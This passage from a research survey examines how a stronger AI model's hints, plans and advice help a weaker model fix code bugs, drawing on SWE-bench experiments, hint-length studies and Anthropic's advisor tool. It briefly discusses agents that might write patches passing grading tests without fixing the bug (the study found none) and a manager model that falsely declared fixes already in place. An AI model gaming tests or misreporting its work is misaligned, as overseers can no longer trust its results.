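The 97% suggests that these models rarely fail for lack of programming skill once they have the right information. But it is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what a real advisor could achieve, because the five signals together contain much of the solution. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the API signal gives two complete calls from the reference solution, "unparse(elem)" for line 111 and another for line 112. The reproduction tests are the same fail-to-pass tests that are later used to grade the patch.

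### Signals that a stronger model finds

A real advisor has no access to the reference solution or the hidden tests. Li and colleagues therefore ran a two-stage experiment on 100 tasks from each dataset. In the first stage, a stronger model had 50 steps to find one signal and write it in the same format as the oracle version. In the second, a weaker model received that signal and had 70 steps to fix the bug. Each model working alone had the same total limit of 120 steps. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the weaker model alone.

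| Benchmark | Stronger model | Weaker model | Reproduction test | Execution context | API usage | Edit location | Regression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 26 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Live | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 24 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Pro, Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 28 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Pro, Go | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 19 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

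With only 100 tasks per dataset, a gain of 2 or 4 points could easily be chance, and so could the difference between 12 and 14. The reproduction test's lead is much less likely to be chance, because it is large, appears in all four rows, and matches the result with oracle signals.

When the weaker model did both stages itself, finding a signal and then using it, its resolve rate rose by at most 4 points. Most of the gain in the table therefore came from what the stronger model contributed, rather than from splitting the work into stages or writing the findings in a tidy format.

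With a reproduction test from the stronger model, the weaker model did better than the stronger model working alone, which is a PGR above 1. One possible reason is that the stronger model has to write a test before the weaker model edits the code, and it might not write one first when it works alone. Another is that the two models may fail on different tasks. The standard error of a resolve rate on 100 tasks is up to 5 points, so a narrow lead over the stronger model would be weak evidence for either explanation.

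These gains came from signals that were often incomplete. Compared with the oracle versions, only 20.5% of the reproduction tests that agents wrote fully reproduced the bug. Another 55.5% missed some cases, and 12.5% did not reproduce the bug at all. In the remaining 11.5%, the agent never worked out how to run the project. The agents' edit locations included 74.9% of the correct files but only 48.2% of the correct lines. A test that covers two of three cases still gives accurate feedback on those two, which may be why partial tests helped so much. A partly wrong list of locations, however, can send the weaker model to the wrong code.

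Pairing GPT-5 with GPT-4o cost more than using GPT-5 alone. Writing the reproduction test with GPT-5 cost $0.39 per task, and the repair with GPT-4o cost another $1.74, while GPT-5 resolved tasks from Verified by itself for an average of $0.35. Anyone willing to let GPT-5 edit the code would have done better to give it the whole job. The experiment is more relevant to a user who wants the weaker model to make the changes for reasons of trust. Even then, the stronger model had to explore the project and run code for dozens of steps to find these signals, which requires far more access than an advisor that only reads and writes text would need.

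### The difference between a hint and a disclosed answer

Because the oracle reproduction tests also grade the patch, an agent could write code that passes them without fixing the bug. Li and colleagues read 50 of the patches and had GPT-5 label the rest, and they found none that did this. When they replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of the required behavior, without the exact checks, the signal's contribution fell by only 4%. Most of the signal's value therefore came from making clear what the repair had to do.

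This rules out the crudest form of leakage, but the summary still came from the hidden tests. OpenAI's audits found tests that require features or names missing from the issue. On such a task, a summary of the tests supplies a requirement that even a skilled model couldn't have found in the issue, so part of the gain comes from correcting a faulty task. The two-stage results are better evidence of what a stronger model can contribute, because it had to infer the requirements from the issue and the code. But it may have remembered some of the fixes, particularly for the older tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

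*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines the same problem for people who build benchmarks. When an issue omits names or requirements, they often add details from the reference solution to the task description. The researchers tried to separate the details a solver needs to pass the tests from those that solve part of the task.

One of their examples is a task from Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. A short declaration gives the name of the required function, "get_best_parsable_locale", the file it belongs in and the arguments it takes. A fuller version, thirteen times as long, also explains how to write the function by giving the system command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise.

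DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 7 of 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro (10.3%) without any of this information and 20 (29.4%) with the declarations. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had seen the reference patch, wrote descriptions of what each function should do. With these added to the declarations, DeepSeek resolved 49 (72.1%). The researchers had another model rate how much of the solution each kind of detail gave away. It rated the declarations at zero but found that the descriptions gave away a good deal.

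The jump to 72.1% is less reliable than it looks. In another part of the study, the same model received declarations and descriptions for the same 68 tasks in a different layout and resolved only 19. The researchers ran each condition once per task and advise against comparing the two figures directly, but a difference of 30 tasks is too large to be ordinary sampling error. Either the layout mattered a great deal, or something else differed between the runs. In that same layout, the descriptions also did not help a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which resolved 38 tasks without added information, 50 with declarations and 39 with both.

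A hint described as "minimal" can still leave little to solve. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025) gave an "interviewer" model the reference solution and had it write minimal hints for a struggling model. One sample hint, about loading a dataset, leaves the model little to do except write out the call. It names the file to change, the function to call, the dataset and its exact configuration, "as shown in the reference solution".

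Hints and disclosed answers differ by degree, and a useful way to tell them apart is by how much the weaker model still has to work out. If it is given a failing test, it must find the cause and design a repair, whereas if it is given a list of exact calls and their line numbers, it mostly has to copy. The distinction matters mainly to users who trust only the weaker model.

### Showing part of a solution

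Researchers also study this boundary by revealing a solution gradually and seeing when the weaker model can finish it. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where a written solution has a natural order and the answer is easy to check.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models different shares of a worked solution, from none to all of it in steps of a tenth. Their aim was to predict the scores of large models from those of small ones, but on the harder problems the set-up closely resembles hints from a stronger model. For AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the solutions and much smaller models tried to use them. Claude then rewrote each solution to stop before the final step and leave out the answer. A search found the answer's digits in 19 of the 600 rewritten solutions, but on inspection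 only 4 actually stated the answer.

The researchers showed the model either only the opening part of a solution or the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. Accuracy rose steadily as they hid fewer words. When they showed only the opening part, accuracy barely moved until the model had most of the solution. At the halfway point, both methods reveal about the same number of words, but the scattered words include some from the late steps, while the first half of a solution may contain little more than the set-up. The number of words is therefore a poor measure of how much a hint helps.

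Some models were too weak to benefit much from hints of any length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, models trained with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations scored at most 12% even when they saw the entire solution except for the answer. These were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

A curve that stays flat and then climbs steeply also appears in the work of Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, who used partial solutions to train models on mathematics. Their method picks the length of each hint so that the model succeeds about half the time, which they show is where it can learn most. To do this, they model accuracy as a function of *p*, the share of the solution revealed:

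accuracy = *b* + (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*p* + *μ*)))

Here *b* is the chance of a lucky guess, *k* sets how steeply accuracy rises, and *μ* is higher when the model is more capable relative to the problem. Suppose *b* is 0, *k* is 20 and *μ* is −0.7. The model then succeeds 2% of the time when the hint contains half of the solution, 50% when it contains seven tenths and 98% when it contains nine tenths. Nearly all of the improvement comes as the hint grows from half to nine tenths of the solution. If hints for software repair behave similarly, a test of one short hint could show no benefit even though a slightly fuller one would work.

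The curve is an average over many attempts, and success on a single problem can be less orderly. An experiment in *Hint Tuning* (2026) split written reasoning into short episodes and revealed them one after another. On 68% to 75% of the problems, a model could succeed with some number of episodes and then fail with one more. The researchers conclude that a few pivotal steps matter more than length and that extra episodes can distract the model, though some of the fluctuation may be chance. The pivotal steps mostly came within the first 25 episodes, and the researchers think they help by setting the direction of the work.

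Over thousands of problems, the fluctuations largely average out. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on about 8,000 training problems with four attempts at each. Without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.6% of the problems. The error rate fell as the hints came closer to a complete solution.

A hint can still give away the answer after the final answer is cut out. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a model solved number puzzles in 1.7% of attempts when it started from a bare opening of about 15 tokens that gave the numbers and the first operation, and in 99.8% when it started from an opening of about 171 tokens in the style of successful reasoning. The researchers found that openings cut from successful reasoning also contain the plan for the rest of the solution, even if they contain no final expression, and that screening out particular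 words doesn't remove that plan. Someone who wants to give a hint without the answer therefore has to check what a reader could infer from it.

In software repair, the closest equivalent of a partial solution is a record of an unfinished repair. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, collected successful repairs by three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They replayed each repair, running the tests after every change, to find the first change that made the tests pass. They then gave a base model everything before that change and let it continue. Some could finish the repair from this point, although base models typically resolve no tasks from the beginning because they can't operate the tools reliably.

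Ten base models had 16 attempts per task to finish the repair from this point. Their ranking by success almost exactly matched the ranking of their fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.988 (1 would be a perfect match). Even with the unfinished repair, the models differed in how well they did, so the last change still took skill. But the record of another model's work, with the edits already in place, is far more help than a paragraph of advice.

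### How much a very short hint can add

Very short hints allow a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the stronger model can only choose one message from a fixed list. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so a list of 2ᵏ messages allows it to send *k* bits. On a given task, let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the weaker model's chance of success with each message, and let *s* be the highest of these. If the weaker model picks a message at random, its chance of success is the average:

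(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … ) ÷ 2ᵏ ≥ *s* ÷ 2ᵏ

The inequality holds because *s* is one of the terms in the sum and none of the others is negative. A random message therefore succeeds at least 2⁻ᵏ times as often as the best one. This bound holds for each task, so it also holds for the average across tasks, even if the best message differs between them.

With 3 bits, the stronger model can choose from eight messages, which might be general instructions such as "reproduce the bug before editing anything" or "check the parent class". If the weaker model resolves 48% of tasks when the stronger model picks the message, it must resolve at least 6% with a message picked at random, because the random pick matches the stronger model's choice one time in eight. If the weaker model instead tries all eight messages on every task and a reliable checker picks out a patch that works, it will resolve at least 48%, because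 one of the eight attempts uses the message the stronger model would have picked.

A 3-bit hint can therefore save the weaker model up to seven extra attempts, but it can't enable a repair that the model doesn't already have the skill to make. The checker is the weak point in practice, because the hidden tests are not available during the work and the reproduction tests that agents write are often incomplete.

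The bound treats all messages as equally likely, but a model usually has some idea of the answer. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, prove a version that takes this into account. In their set-up, a model works toward a research idea by asking multiple-choice questions and giving a probability for each possible answer. A guide who knows the idea picks the right answer. An answer to which the model gave probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits, so less expected answers count as more bits. If the guidance takes *K* bits on average, the model would have had at least a 2⁻ᴷ chance of reaching the idea without the guide by picking answers according to its own probabilities.

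The worked example is ResNet, a well-known design for neural networks. The model first generates a question about which field the idea belongs to and gives computer vision a probability of 0.30. The guide picks computer vision, which takes 1.74 bits. After two more questions, the total is 7.38 bits and the model produces the right idea. Its chance of producing it without the guide was at least 2⁻⁷·³⁸, or about 1 in 167.

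The same calculation shows that an edit location can give a model less information than the size of the codebase suggests. The average SWE-bench project has 438,000 lines of code, so picking out one line would take about 19 bits if every line were equally likely. But a weaker model that has read the issue may already give the right file a probability of 0.25, in which case naming that file gives it only 2 bits. The same hint may be much more useful to a model that would never have looked in that file.

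For advice of ordinary length, the bound guarantees nothing useful. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry up to 16.6 bits and a 500-token hint up to 8,300. Ordinary prose carries far less, but even at one bit per token, the bound guarantees a random message only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the success rate of the best one. The typical human fix in SWE-bench edits about 15 lines, so 500 tokens can usually hold a whole patch, and a limit of that size cannot ensure that the weaker model does the repair itself. The bound also applies to bad outcomes. If a 3-bit message can cause a harmful result 48% of the time, random 3-bit messages would cause it at least 6% of the time. The bound fails if a short message can point to text stored elsewhere, such as a file that the stronger model wrote earlier.

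### How short advice can be in practice

The evidence on shortening ordinary advice is thin. Anthropic tested length limits on its advisor tool and detected no loss of quality, but it used only 40 hard reasoning problems per setting, too few to rule out a substantial loss. Without a limit, the advisor produced an average of about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call. A limit of 2,048 tokens reduced this roughly sevenfold, to about 630 to 840, and the advice was almost never cut off. The minimum limit of 1,024 tokens reduced it to about 370 to 480, but around a tenth of the calls were cut off.

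The token counts include the advisor's private reasoning, which the executor never sees, so much of the saving may have come from shorter reasoning, with little change in the advice. The advisor can also plan its answer to fit the tokens it has left, so the result doesn't show that cutting off the end of long advice would be harmless. The problems tested reasoning, whereas a hint about a bug may need to quote file names, code or a test.

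Developers can also ask for shorter advice directly. Anthropic suggests adding a line to the user's message that asks the advisor for fewer than 80 words and "a focused starting point, not a comprehensive plan". This placement worked best of those it tried. The advisor sometimes goes over the limit, so Anthropic recommends asking for about 80% of the length the developer will accept.

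## A plan written before the work starts

The simplest way to use a stronger model's advice is to ask for all of it at the start. The stronger model reads the issue, often with some of the project's code, and writes a plan. The weaker model receives the plan in its prompt and carries out the repair with no further help.

Gandhi and colleagues did this in the fixed pipeline described earlier, whose search step found the right file about 92% of the time. The stronger model read the issue and the retrieved files and wrote a plan that named the file containing the bug, explained the cause, described a fix and listed the steps to carry it out. They instructed it in the prompt not to write patches or specific edits. The weaker model then wrote the edits with the plan in its prompt.

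### Twelve ways to combine two models

Gandhi and colleagues compared plans with eleven other ways of combining a weaker and a stronger model on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the weaker model and o4-mini as the stronger one. In a handover, the stronger model does some or all of the repair itself.

| Strategy | Type | What happens | Resolve rate | Cost |
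|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | | | 15.3% | $4.53 |
| Plan | Hint | The stronger model writes a plan for the issue | 29.3% | $29.68 |
| Issue notes | Hint | It writes 7 to 10 questions and answers about the issue | 25.7% | $25.60 |
| Repository summary | Hint | It describes the project as a whole | 14.3% | $4.85 |
| Repository notes | Hint | It writes 15 to 20 questions and answers about the project | 14.7% | $4.70 |
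| Random examples | Hint | The weaker model sees one or five of the stronger model's successful fixes from the same project | 13.7–14.0% | $5.06–5.79 |
| Similar examples | Hint | The same, but with fixes for similar issues | 13.7–15.7% | $4.80–6.52 |
| Repository structure | Neither | A program lists how parts of the code refer to each other | 13.7% | $4.29 |
| Stronger model first | Handover | The stronger model writes a patch and the weaker one revises it | 41.7% | $25.34 |
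| Prompt reduction | Handover | The weaker model trims the code and the stronger one writes the fix | 27.3% | $56.02 |
| Weaker model routes | Handover | The weaker model decides which of the two gets each task | 24.0% | $17.90 |
| Stronger model routes | Handover | The stronger model decides | 21.3% | $36.34 |
| Weaker model first | Handover | The stronger model steps in if the weaker one produces no valid patch | 15.3% | $6.06 |
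| o4-mini alone | | | 45.3% | $33.33 |

Of the six hint strategies, only the two written for the specific issue helped. The plan raised the number of resolved tasks from 46 to 88, for a PGR of 0.47, and the issue notes raised it to 77. Notes about the whole project and examples of other fixes changed the score by at most two points, too little to distinguish from chance on 300 tasks. Gandhi and colleagues think such material is too coarse and may distract the weaker model from the issue.

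They tested five other pairs of models as well. PGR in this table is for the plan.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Weaker alone | With issue notes | With plan | Stronger alone | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% | 25.7% | 29.3% | 45.3% | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 33.7% | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.3% | 22.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% | 0.37 |
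| o3-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 14.3% | 19.0% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 0.41 |
| o3-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.7% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 33.7% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.7% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 15.3% | 0 |

Four of the six plans recovered between 37% and 47% of the gap. Both exceptions involve the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. GPT-4o-mini's plans helped it find the right code to edit, and 37% of the lines it edited were the right ones, up from 25%. But it resolved no more tasks, and the share of its patches in a valid format fell from 60% to 48%.

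GPT-4o-mini had the same problem to a lesser degree. Gandhi and colleagues scored how well each model's edits matched the lines in the human fix, with 100 as a perfect match. GPT-4o-mini scored 30 alone and 44 with o4-mini's plans, while o4-mini scored 48 alone. The plans therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the two models in finding the right lines, but less than half of the gap in resolving tasks. In *ORACLE-SWE*, correct edit locations also helped much less than a test that reproduced the bug.

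### The cost of a plan

When o4-mini wrote the plan and a weaker model carried it out, the runs cost 89% as much as having o4-mini do everything, and they resolved far fewer tasks. The stronger model has to read the same files and diagnose the same bug whether it writes a plan or a patch, and writing the patch after that adds little to the cost.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested the stronger model with a single attempt at each patch and no retries if the format was wrong. With o4-mini, this cost $23.62 for all 300 tasks and resolved 38.0% of them. In all six pairs, the single attempt cost less than the plan and resolved more tasks than the weaker model did with the plan. A plan is therefore a poor way to save money in this set-up. It makes more sense for someone who doesn't want the stronger model to write the code.

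The 40% saving mentioned earlier came from letting the stronger model write the first patch. With o3-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this resolved 33.0% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for o3-mini alone. A single attempt by o3-mini resolves 26.3%, so the weaker model's revisions added about 7 percentage points. Much of this gain probably came from fixing the patches' format, because the share of valid patches rose from 69% to 87%. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B revised the patches instead, the score stayed at 26.3%, so all of the successes could have come from o3-mini.

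### Letting the weaker model explore first

A stronger model can write a better-informed plan if the weaker one explores the project first. Liu (2026) tested this in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* with a system called ManagerWorker. The "manager", Claude Sonnet 4.6, handles only text and has no access to the project. The "worker", GPT-5-mini, can open files, run commands and edit code.

The manager reads the issue and writes two or three small research tasks, such as finding a particular function and reporting what it does. Workers carry these out in parallel and send back short reports. The manager can ask for more research, up to three rounds in all, and then writes a plan that covers the cause of the bug, the places to edit, the exact changes to make and what to leave alone. The worker implements the plan, and the manager reviews the patch and can send it back with corrections, up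 to a limit of three attempts.

On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5-mini resolved 101 alone (51%) and 124 under Sonnet's direction (62%). Sonnet resolved 120 alone (60%). The PGR is 23/19, or about 1.2, but a difference of four tasks is not good evidence that the pair is better than Sonnet. On the 50 tasks where Liu compared results task by task, the pair resolved 28 of the 29 that Sonnet resolved alone, plus four others.

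Liu also tried two variations to find out where the gain came from:

- In a thinner version of the system, GPT-5-mini worked freely and Sonnet only reviewed the result. This pair resolved 106 of 199 tasks (53%), barely more than GPT-5-mini alone. Most of the gain in the full system therefore seems to come from the directed exploration and the plan. The comparison is not entirely clean, because Liu improved the thinner version twice during the first 150 tasks.
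- In another version, GPT-5-mini played both roles in the full system. It resolved 21 of 50 tasks, against 22 when it worked alone and 32 with Sonnet as manager. Liu concludes that a weak manager makes things worse, but one task is too small a difference to show that. The result does show that the steps alone were not enough, and that the gain depended on what Sonnet wrote.

Some of this help may not count as hints. The prompt calls for the manager to give exact changes, ideally as a block of text to find and another to replace it with. When Sonnet provides these, the worker mostly just has to copy them, which is closer to being given the solution than a hint. Sonnet also helps again after the first patch, so the 62% doesn't measure the effect of the plan alone.

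Liu estimates that Sonnet processed about 6,600 tokens per task as manager and 30,000 alone, while GPT-5-mini processed 60,000 as worker and 15,000 alone. The pair used more than twice as many tokens as Sonnet alone, so the arrangement saves money only if the weaker model is much cheaper per token. Liu based these estimates on typical prompt sizes, not on bills.

In Liu's early trials, the manager did worse when it had direct access to the project. With access, Sonnet tended to read a file and declare that the fix was already in place. Versions with access resolved at most one of five trial tasks, while a text-only manager resolved two, and three once it could ask for further exploration. Liu thinks this happened because developers train models to do a whole job themselves, so a model with tools stops delegating. Five tasks are far too few to settle the matter, and the planners in the study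 by Gandhi and colleagues helped even though they had read the relevant code.

### Plans for faster graphics code

Plans from a stronger model have also helped with programming CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The task is to make the kernels faster without changing their results. Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, tested whether a weaker model writes better kernels when a stronger one plans the changes.

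They began with a long optimization run by another model, GLM-4.5-Air, and saved every version of the code it produced. This gave all the models the same starting points. For each version, software tools checked the code for errors, analyzed its loops and measured its speed. One model turned these reports into a plan, and then either the same model or a different one had five attempts to write an improved kernel. An attempt succeeded if the new kernel gave correct results, whether or not it was faster. The weaker models were DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

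Both weaker models succeeded more often with a stronger model's plans than with their own. They had a plan in both conditions, and only the source of the plan changed. The gains were larger when both models came from the same family, as when DeepSeek-R1 planned for DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B planned for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Chong and colleagues suggest that models with similar training can interpret each other's plans more easily. Two families are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to test more pairs.

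The weaker models usually still performed worse than the stronger ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes temporarily overtook the model guiding it, mainly by producing more correct kernels. According to the researchers, it implemented the plans conservatively, while the stronger models used riskier approaches to increase speed.

In a further test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote plans and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the code for 50 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU programs. The resulting programs ran between 2.08 and 10.32 times as fast as the output of torch.compile, a standard automatic optimizer. The system needed about 40% fewer rounds of revision than the same software without guidance. But the system also controlled which tool reports the models saw at each stage, so the plans account for only part of the improvement.

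### Guidance written once and reused

Writing a new plan for every task is expensive, so developers also write general guidance that an agent can use on many tasks. A common form is a file called AGENTS.md, which an agent loads at the start of each session. It typically describes how a project is organized, which commands run its tests and what conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and several coding agents can write the file themselves.

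Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested these files with four models on SWE-bench Lite and on CtxBench, a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects. When each model used a file it had written itself, the average resolve rate fell by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on CtxBench. Neither drop was statistically significant, but costs rose significantly, by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the resolve rate on CtxBench by 2.4%. That gain could also be chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

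The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 Mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder files written by two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with the files that the weaker models had written for themselves, these raised the resolve rate by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but lowered it by 3% on CtxBench, so having a stronger model write the files made no consistent difference.

The agents acted on what the files said. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. With the files, they also ran more tests, searched more files and used more tokens on reasoning. But a description of the project's layout did not help them reach the right file in fewer steps. Repository summaries also made no clear difference in the study by Gandhi and colleagues. A capable agent can learn how a project is organized by looking at it, and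 a general description doesn't show which part contains the bug.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which context files saved OpenAI's Codex agents time and tokens, but notes that the study did not control for how the guidance reached the agent. Gloaguen and colleagues used only Python projects, and the models may already know Python's usual tools well enough to need little guidance.

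Results for "skills" are more encouraging, at least when people write them. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material, that an agent can open when needed. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 37.6% to 49.2% on the 16 software engineering tasks.

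These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose skills of above-average quality and rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark from the University of Oxford, is meant to be closer to ordinary use. In one condition the agent must choose from a library of installed skills, and in another it carries over memory from earlier work.

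Models solved fewer tasks with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In three of the combinations, one session wrote skills for a task and a fresh session of the same model then tried to solve it with them. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills, while human-selected skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In some runs the second session never found the new skills, and in others it followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. Writing the skills also sometimes interfered with the later work. The result shows that bad guidance can make a model do worse than it would alone. It doesn't rule out useful skills from a stronger model, because the same model wrote and used the skills, as in most of the AGENTS.md tests.

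Longer guidance was not better. Scores rose 19.0 points on tasks with short skills and 21.5 on tasks with standard-length ones, but only 0.7 on tasks with the most comprehensive documentation. These were different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Li and colleagues also examined cases where skills hurt. Some of those skills prescribed more procedure than the task needed, and others replaced an approach the model would have used successfully.

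### Why early plans fail

A stronger model that plans before anyone has run the code has to guess at some of the facts. In the plotting library example, the user complains that text gets larger, so a model that has read only the complaint might reasonably plan a repair to the font code. The weaker model tried to repair the font code, which was the wrong place. Saving the figure twice and inspecting the result would have exposed the mistake, but a plan written beforehand can't use that result.

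A plan can be unreliable even when each of its assumptions is probably right. If it rests on four independent assumptions about the code, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Liu gives an example from Astropy, an astronomy library. One version of ManagerWorker resolved an issue there only because the worker added a parameter, "start_line", that was not in the plan. The need for it became apparent during implementation. None of the exploration reports had mentioned it, and the manager could not have known to ask.

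The weaker model therefore needs some freedom to depart from the plan, but too much freedom causes other problems. Liu tested three sets of instructions on 50 tasks. When the worker had to follow the plan exactly, it resolved 26 tasks and submitted no patch on eight, often because the code differed from what the manager had assumed. When it could use its own judgment throughout, it resolved 27, but it sometimes abandoned a correct plan or made unrelated changes. The best result, 32 tasks, came from letting the worker use its judgment on the first attempt and then making it follow the manager's corrections exactly, which the manager wrote after seeing what went wrong. The sample is small, and identical runs of the system can differ by one task in ten or more.

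Chong and colleagues tested the role of evidence more directly by taking away the tool reports. In this part of the study, the models did not receive plans from a stronger one. The researchers published two figures for each generation of kernels: the average effect of planning on the success rate, and how much that effect increased when the planner had the reports. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in the third generation, these were −0.013 and 0.333. The effect of planning was therefore:

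- without the reports: −0.013 − 0.333/2 ≈ −0.18
- with the reports: −0.013 + 0.333/2 ≈ +0.15

Over the whole run, planning raised the success rate by 15 percentage points when the model had the reports as evidence, and lowered it by 18 when it didn't. The effect varied considerably between generations. In the first generation, planning raised the success rate by 20 points with or without the reports.

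They also shuffled the reports at random within each generation, so that planners received reports about the wrong kernels. The planners got as much feedback as before, but success fell for all four models, including the two stronger ones.

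## Advice given during the work

If the stronger model waits until the weaker one has read some code and run something, it can base its advice on what happened. But someone then has to decide when to give the advice, and if it comes too late, the weaker model may already be committed to the wrong repair.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic released a tool for this kind of advice on April 9, 2026. The executor finds the advisor in its list of tools, next to the command line and the file editor, and decides for itself when to call it. A call has five steps:

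1. The executor outputs a call to the advisor with an empty input. Anything it did put there would not reach the advisor.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole transcript. This includes the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in its current turn.
3. The advisor writes its advice. It has no tools, so it cannot open a file or run a test.
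4. The server discards the advisor's private reasoning and adds only the advice to the executor's conversation. With some advisor models, the server encrypts the advice so that the executor can read it but the developer cannot.
5. The executor continues the task.

The empty input matters because a model that has misunderstood a bug is likely to ask the wrong question. The executor in the plotting library example might ask how to stop a font from growing, and a good answer would not fix the save routine. An advisor that reads the whole transcript can notice that the executor is working on the wrong part of the program. The executor can still raise a question in the text it writes before the call. In its suggested prompt for coding, Anthropic tells the executor to do this when the advice contradicts something it has found, by stating the conflict and calling the advisor again.

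The advisor receives only the transcript, so it can't check code that the executor never opened. Each call also processes the transcript again at the stronger model's price. Developers can have the server store the part already processed, but storage costs extra and pays off only from about the third call.

If a call fails, the executor receives an error message and continues without advice. Developers who use the tool in their own software can limit the number of calls. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cannot set a limit and can only ask the model to consult more or less often.

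### Anthropic's results and their conditions

Sonnet 4.6 at high effort gained 2.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The advised run also used Anthropic's suggested prompt and lacked the solo run's extended thinking, so the gain reflects all three changes. If extended thinking normally helps Sonnet on these tasks, the advice and prompt together added more than 2.7 points.

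The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, was fairer because Sonnet had thinking off and medium effort both with and without the advisor. Neither run used the suggested prompt. Anthropic reports a higher score and a lower cost per task with the advisor, averaged over five attempts. Since thinking was off in both runs, it can't explain the lower cost. The result therefore supports the idea that good advice can save more money than it costs by shortening the work.

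The largest gain was on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Both runs had thinking off, and Haiku did not use the suggested prompt. Each run made one attempt at each of 1,266 problems, giving standard errors of 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the 21.5-point gain is too large to be due to chance.

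Anthropic adds that advised Haiku scored 29% below Sonnet alone and cost 85% less. If the 29% is relative to Sonnet's score, Sonnet scored about 58%, and the advice closed a little over half of the gap between Haiku and Sonnet (21.5 of 38.3 points). PGR uses the advisor's own score, so it would be lower than that fraction if Opus did better than Sonnet on the same problems. For comparison, PGR was about 0.53 for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro.

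### Telling the executor when to consult

Executors tend to consult the stronger model too rarely on coding tasks unless the developer gives more guidance on when to do so. Anthropic's suggested prompt is meant to produce two or three calls per task. The first should come after some initial exploration, but before the executor writes anything or commits to an interpretation. The last should come when the task appears complete, and the executor should save its work first in case the session ends during the call. In between, it should consult when errors keep recurring or when it is considering a change of approach.

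Anthropic also tested stronger measures, including a reminder added before the executor's second turn if it had not yet consulted, and a rule that the executor must consult before its first edit, even a single-line one.

| Measure | Executor and tasks | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder before turn 2 | Haiku 4.5 | about +7 points |
| Reminder before turn 2 | Sonnet | no measurable effect |
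| Reminder before turn 2 | Opus | slightly lower |
| Reminder before turn 2 | Tasks where the first call normally came at turn 7 or later | −3 to −4 points |
| Prompt with consult-before-editing rule | Haiku 4.5, coding | about +7.5 points |
| Prompt with consult-before-editing rule | Haiku 4.5, browsing | about −4 points |
| Prompt with consult-before-editing rule | Opus, tasks where it had consulted too little | +7 to +10 points |
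| Prompt with consult-before-editing rule | Opus, mixed tasks | roughly 0 |

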